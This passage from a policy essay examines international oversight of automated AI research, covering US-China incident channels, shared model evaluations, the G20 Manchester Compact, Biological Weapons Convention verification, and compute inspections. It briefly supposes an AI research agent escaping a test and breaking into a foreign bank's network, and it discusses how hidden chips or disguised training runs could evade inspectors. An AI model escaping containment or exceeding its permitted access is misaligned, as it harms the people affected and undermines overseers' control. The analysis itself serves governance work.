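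Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, doubts that officials could write sound standards now. His doubt is a strong objection to a ceiling, which depends on judging whether safeguards are adequate. Lifland largely agrees about the science and expects contested judgement calls, but would still rather give the government the power to block a model than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Ball's doubt applies less to a wait or a compute cap, because an official can count 90 days or check a percentage without knowing whether the model is safe.

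Putting off the design of pacing mechanisms has risks too. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means and that many proposed mechanisms are flawed, but still expects governments to try it eventually. If no one has designed a good version by then, governments will use a bad one. Something like this happened in 2026, when Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, which were not designed for pacing AI research.

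Delay also means lost lives and money. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying a model by four months would postpone every treatment that depended on it by up to four months. Moving computing power to customers would offset part of this loss by letting them use existing models more. Fist and colleagues are wary of slowing AI too early, but they warn that unmanaged disruption could provoke a backlash, such as broad bans on new data centres, that would delay the benefits for longer.

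Some critics think the proposals are far too weak. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, seek an international agreement, and expect to need many years to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Leicht calls it a blunder to stop and then have to resume from a worse position. The evidence on how long safety research takes is too limited to settle the disagreement, but a 14-day wait would be too short for a company that accepts Lifland's timescale.

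Companies worry most that a developer that slows down will give its competitors an advantage. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no developer feels able to slow down alone. A law binding every frontier developer in a country would solve this problem domestically if auditors could catch cheating, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal. Neither argument would reassure an American company for long if its foreign rivals didn't slow down.

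## Agreeing on oversight across borders

A country that slows its AI research will want evidence that its rivals are slowing too. An escaped AI agent or virus can also harm countries that had no say in the research. An international regime would therefore have to share warnings, let governments rely on each other's safety tests, and verify that everyone keeps to agreed limits. The US and China have agreed to set up a warning channel but have published no rules for using it. An international network has agreed on methods for one simple kind of AI test. No government has a reliable way to verify a limit on another country's AI research. The treaty banning biological weapons has had no verification system for half a century.

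### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety. Former US officials think the talks can give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). In Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials an alert system that would let each side flag AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

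Five days later, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China published nearly the same text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, each three sentences long.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that no public material explained who would staff the U.S.-China alert channel, which incidents should trigger an alert or what to do after one. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

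Suppose an American company's research agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese bank's network. The bank sees an intrusion from US servers. A useful warning would include the systems the agent had entered, the times, a way to block it, and an assurance to Beijing that no US agency had ordered the intrusion. Beijing would have reason to doubt the assurance, since a government caught spying would offer the same one. Details that the bank could check against its own logs would make the message more believable.

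The channel can't be faster than reporting within each country, because Washington can't pass on news that a company hasn't given it. A channel between two governments also doesn't inform a third, so it would not have included Australia, which learned of the Medicare breach after 84 days. GovAI recommends international incident-sharing, and nuclear safety offers a good precedent. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted a convention that requires a country where a nuclear accident occurs to notify the countries it may affect. The convention specifies what the notice should contain, including the time, place and nature of the accident.

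### The Trump–Xi talks in November

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the commitment from the same interview, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only "major" military operations. A commander who let software choose a single target might break the first version but comply with the second.

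Reuters bases its report of the agreement on Bessent's account and quotes no written text. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

The commitment could still reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it covers military decisions and would not stop a company from letting AI build its own successor. Other plans are more relevant to overseeing research. Bessent expected the November talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems, though China's public summary did not list that subject. The two governments also plan to share best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

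### Relying on another country's tests

If a model passes a safety test in Britain, no other country has to accept the result. Duplicate testing may catch mistakes, but it takes time. Ten consecutive 30-day reviews would take 300 days, by which time the model would be out of date. Countries could avoid this delay by recognising each other's evaluations, much as aviation authorities rely on each other's safety approvals for aircraft.

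A network of public AI institutes, founded in November 2024, is best placed to arrange this. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took over as coordinator, according to its government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice guide, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

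*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to choose and run tests that software grades, and how to get a model to show its full ability. Suppose two institutes test the same model. One allows five attempts at each problem and reports a score of 70%, while the other allows one attempt and reports 40%. Both scores may be right, but a government comparing them could think they describe different models. The guide recommends grading every model's answers the same way. It allows evaluators to adjust the prompts and settings to measure each model's best performance, but recommends that they record each adjustment.

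The guide is useful groundwork, but it leaves out most of what an overseer of automated research would need. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so overseers can't use it to decide whether a score indicates that a model is safe. It also excludes tests of safeguards, studies of how much AI helps people, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Nor does it cover agents, which do much of the automated research, although many of its practices apply to them. The network plans to give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

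To recognise another country's result, a country also needs enough information to check it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's contribution to the network's work, recommends that evaluators provide enough for others to understand, trust and use their results responsibly. But an institute can't safely publish questions about making a biological weapon. A second institute could instead repeat a random sample of the tests in a secure room and confirm the scores without removing the questions.

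National interests may be a bigger obstacle to agreement than differences in method. NIST (2026) said in February that the US institute would keep advocating for American interests in the network. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI, which is hard to reconcile with relying on AISI's results. China is not a member, so even full agreement within the network would leave out the second-largest AI power.

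### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The G20, a group of major economies, includes the US and China. At a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September 2026, G20 innovation ministers (2026) called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing for international discussions. Their statement contains no duty to report AI incidents, test frontier models or limit research. It encourages members to advance "measurement science for AI", which could support the network's work on testing.

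The accompanying *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) ask governments to rely on existing rules where they can and to consider what people lose when new technology arrives late. They support international cooperation if it is voluntary. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said all 20 members had agreed to the ministers' statement, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

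Less than three months later, Britain proposed something much more ambitious. It will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four guardrails on 30 November in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
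- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is useful and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham's main reason was the danger of recursive self-improvement, so this is the intergovernmental plan most closely related to automated research. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But the guardrails are still only headings, with no definition of "quickly", no details of what access independent experts would have, and no explanation of how one country would check that another was complying. They also set no limit on the pace of research.

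Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. One argument for this order is that a British law would be hard to enforce against American companies. But waiting could delay the law by years, because G20 leaders might not sign the compact until the end of 2027. Parliament could meanwhile give AISI the power to demand access to models, which would also show other countries how such a power works.

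Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the US and China to take part. Each might accept duties that the other also accepted, especially on reporting incidents. An agreement without both countries would do little to reassure companies that worry about losing a race.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biology already has a nearly universal treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has about 190 member states. It bans them from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban applies regardless of an agent's origin or how it was made, so it covers a virus designed by AI. However, the treaty has no provision on AI and places no specific duties on developers of design tools or operators of automated laboratories.

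The Biological Weapons Convention's greatest weakness is that it has no system for verifying compliance. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Members are also supposed to submit yearly declarations about certain laboratories, outbreaks and other relevant activities, but many don't, and nobody routinely inspects the sites to check that the declarations are accurate.

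Governments previously spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol with declarations and visits, until the US rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and commercial secrets at risk. In 2022 members created a working group to look at verification again, along with subjects such as scientific advances. The group aimed to finish by the end of 2025 but did not agree on a verification system. The next review conference, due by the end of 2027, could adopt one, but decisions need consensus, so any member can block it.

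National oversight is limited too. The 2021 Global Health Security Index found that 94% of 195 countries had no national measures to oversee dual-use research, meaning research that people could use for good or harm. Only about a dozen countries had any. Some others may have acted since, but a treaty body would have very few national regulators to rely on. National rules for synthetic DNA are also patchy.

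Informal talks between American and Chinese experts may help. Teran describes them as an important channel on biosecurity and AI safety, and thinks Bessent's remarks after the May summit could point to official cooperation on both.

### Using AI to find treaty violations

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention using an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would work. It could, for instance, compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, its equipment purchases and satellite images, and flag inconsistencies. AI is well suited to reading such records in many languages, a task that would take a small treaty staff years.

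The system would be much worse at proving a violation. Suppose it monitors 10,000 laboratories, five of which secretly work on weapons. If it detects four of the five and wrongly flags only 1% of the others, it will flag about 104 laboratories, of which about 100 are innocent. The list would be a good starting point for inspections, but the convention gives nobody the right to carry them out.

Members would also have to trust the system. A country under suspicion could object that an American company had trained the model. An international body could weaken that objection by running several models from different countries and publishing its methods, but the country could still feed them false records. The US proposal could make a verification system cheaper to run, but members would still have to agree to visits, which they have failed to do for decades.

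### What inspectors could check

AI is easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because the largest training runs happen at a few very large sites, while biological research is spread across thousands of universities, hospitals and companies. An inspection agency could realistically keep staff at every leading AI data centre, but not at every laboratory that can alter a virus.

| Subject of the check | From outside | On site | What could stay hidden |
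|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Satellite images, power lines and cooling equipment | Number of chips and how they are connected | What the chips are computing |
| AI chips | Factory output and sales records | Serial numbers | Smuggled chips and those sold before anyone kept a register |
| Declared training runs | Very little | Logs, and repeats of parts of the run | Undeclared runs elsewhere |
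| Algorithmic advances | Published papers | Code and interviews with staff | Ideas that researchers keep to themselves |
| DNA synthesis machines | Sales records | Machine logs and screening software | Old or modified machines |
| Small biology laboratories | Papers and purchases | Samples, records and interviews | The purpose of work that looks legitimate |

Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 AI chips need roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. But inspectors can't tell from an electricity meter whether the chips are being used for a forbidden training run or for a chatbot serving customers.

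To check a declared run, inspectors need evidence from the chips. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training and that the developer keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints matched the record. They could also repeat short parts of the training to check that the record was genuine. If a company secretly used 1% of a site's chips for a forbidden run, inspecting 300 random chips would give about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one chip used in that run, provided nobody could forge or erase the fingerprints.

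Hidden hardware is a harder problem. The table below shows how long chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take to reach 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the US state laws. That speed is roughly what a leading chip from 2023 achieves, and newer chips are faster.

| Chips | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years |
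| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1,400 megawatts | 3 days |

A company with 1,000 unregistered chips in an ordinary building would pose little threat to a limit of this kind, but one with 10,000 could break it in under a year. If algorithms became three times as efficient in a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, the 10,000 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 96 days. An agreement would therefore have to keep lowering its computing limit, and inspectors would have to find more sites as the limit fell.

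Researchers can test many new ideas in small experiments on hardware they already own. No satellite or sales register could reveal those experiments. Inspectors might slow the use of a new algorithm by watching the large sites where it would have the most effect, but they couldn't stop researchers from discovering it.

Oversight of biology has similar blind spots from the start, because a dangerous project can fit in one room. Monitoring DNA orders helps only when a laboratory orders from an outside supplier. Teran notes that a science hub in Shanghai is bringing AI design, synthesis and testing together at one site. An inspector would have to visit such a site, or require secure logs from its machines, to learn what it had made.

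### A consortium and a test data centre

Fist and colleagues propose that the US develop verification technology before it needs an agreement. The government's AI testing centre would lead an AI Verification Consortium with industry. The consortium would build prototypes and provide hardware for government, companies and nonprofits to test them on. Philanthropists would fund prizes for solutions, and two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would set up their own research programmes.

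The consortium would also coordinate construction of a "fully verifiable data center". The best use of it would be to stage attempts at cheating. One team could hide a forbidden training run among ordinary customer requests while another tried to find it without seeing the company's secrets. After enough rounds, negotiators would know how often the method worked, how much computing power it used and how much confidential information it leaked. Chinese engineers would have little reason to trust results from an all-American test, so at least part of the facility should be open for them to attack.

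Fist and colleagues want the US to use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities. They also recommend that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their cooperation, which would provide some protection if talks failed. But their report also calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and China may suspect that a register of its chips would help Washington enforce those controls. Negotiators could reduce that suspicion by giving the register to a neutral body and restricting its use to the agreement.

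The consortium is worth funding even if China never signs an agreement, because auditors would need the same tools to enforce a domestic limit on research computing.

### Inspection timetables and research cycles

Some arms control inspections are fast, despite the field's reputation for slowness. The third column compares several timetables with the roughly 20 days that each later round took in Ginkgo's automated laboratory.

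| Existing procedure | Time involved | In 20-day research rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention, due on 15 April | 105 to 469 days after the event | 5 to 23 |
| Target for detecting the diversion of separated plutonium | One month | 1.5 |
| Challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Up to about 5 days from the minimum notice to access | 0.25 |
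| Short-notice access under the nuclear Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or 2 hours during some visits | 0.05 or less |

Yearly declarations are too slow for automated research. A five-day challenge inspection could catch a biology project halfway through a round, although staff might have time to remove samples. For AI, five days is ample time to delete an experiment or move it to computers in another country. Fast inspections also don't help if no country requests them, and no country has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, which took effect in 1997. Accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step, so routine inspections, which require no accusation, are more likely to happen.

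The International Atomic Energy Agency sets its nuclear target according to how quickly a country could turn the material into part of a weapon, which suggests a better way to schedule inspections. By the same logic, monthly visits might be frequent enough for a site that needs 29 days for a forbidden training run. A site that needs three days could start and finish a run between visits, so it would need continuous monitoring, with sealed logs on the chips and inspectors who stay there.

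Resident inspectors have been used before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at a data centre would have a harder job, because a model can be sent out over a network. They would have to monitor network connections as well as doors.

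Even continuous monitoring won't help if the computing limit is out of date. Governments can't renegotiate a treaty every time a company releases a model. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members tighten limits on listed chemicals without new ratification, but the changes normally take six months to bind everyone. At the current pace, a frontier developer would release two or three models in that time. An AI agreement would work better with a formula that automatically lowers the limit as algorithms improve, a technical body to measure the improvement, and a short period for objections.
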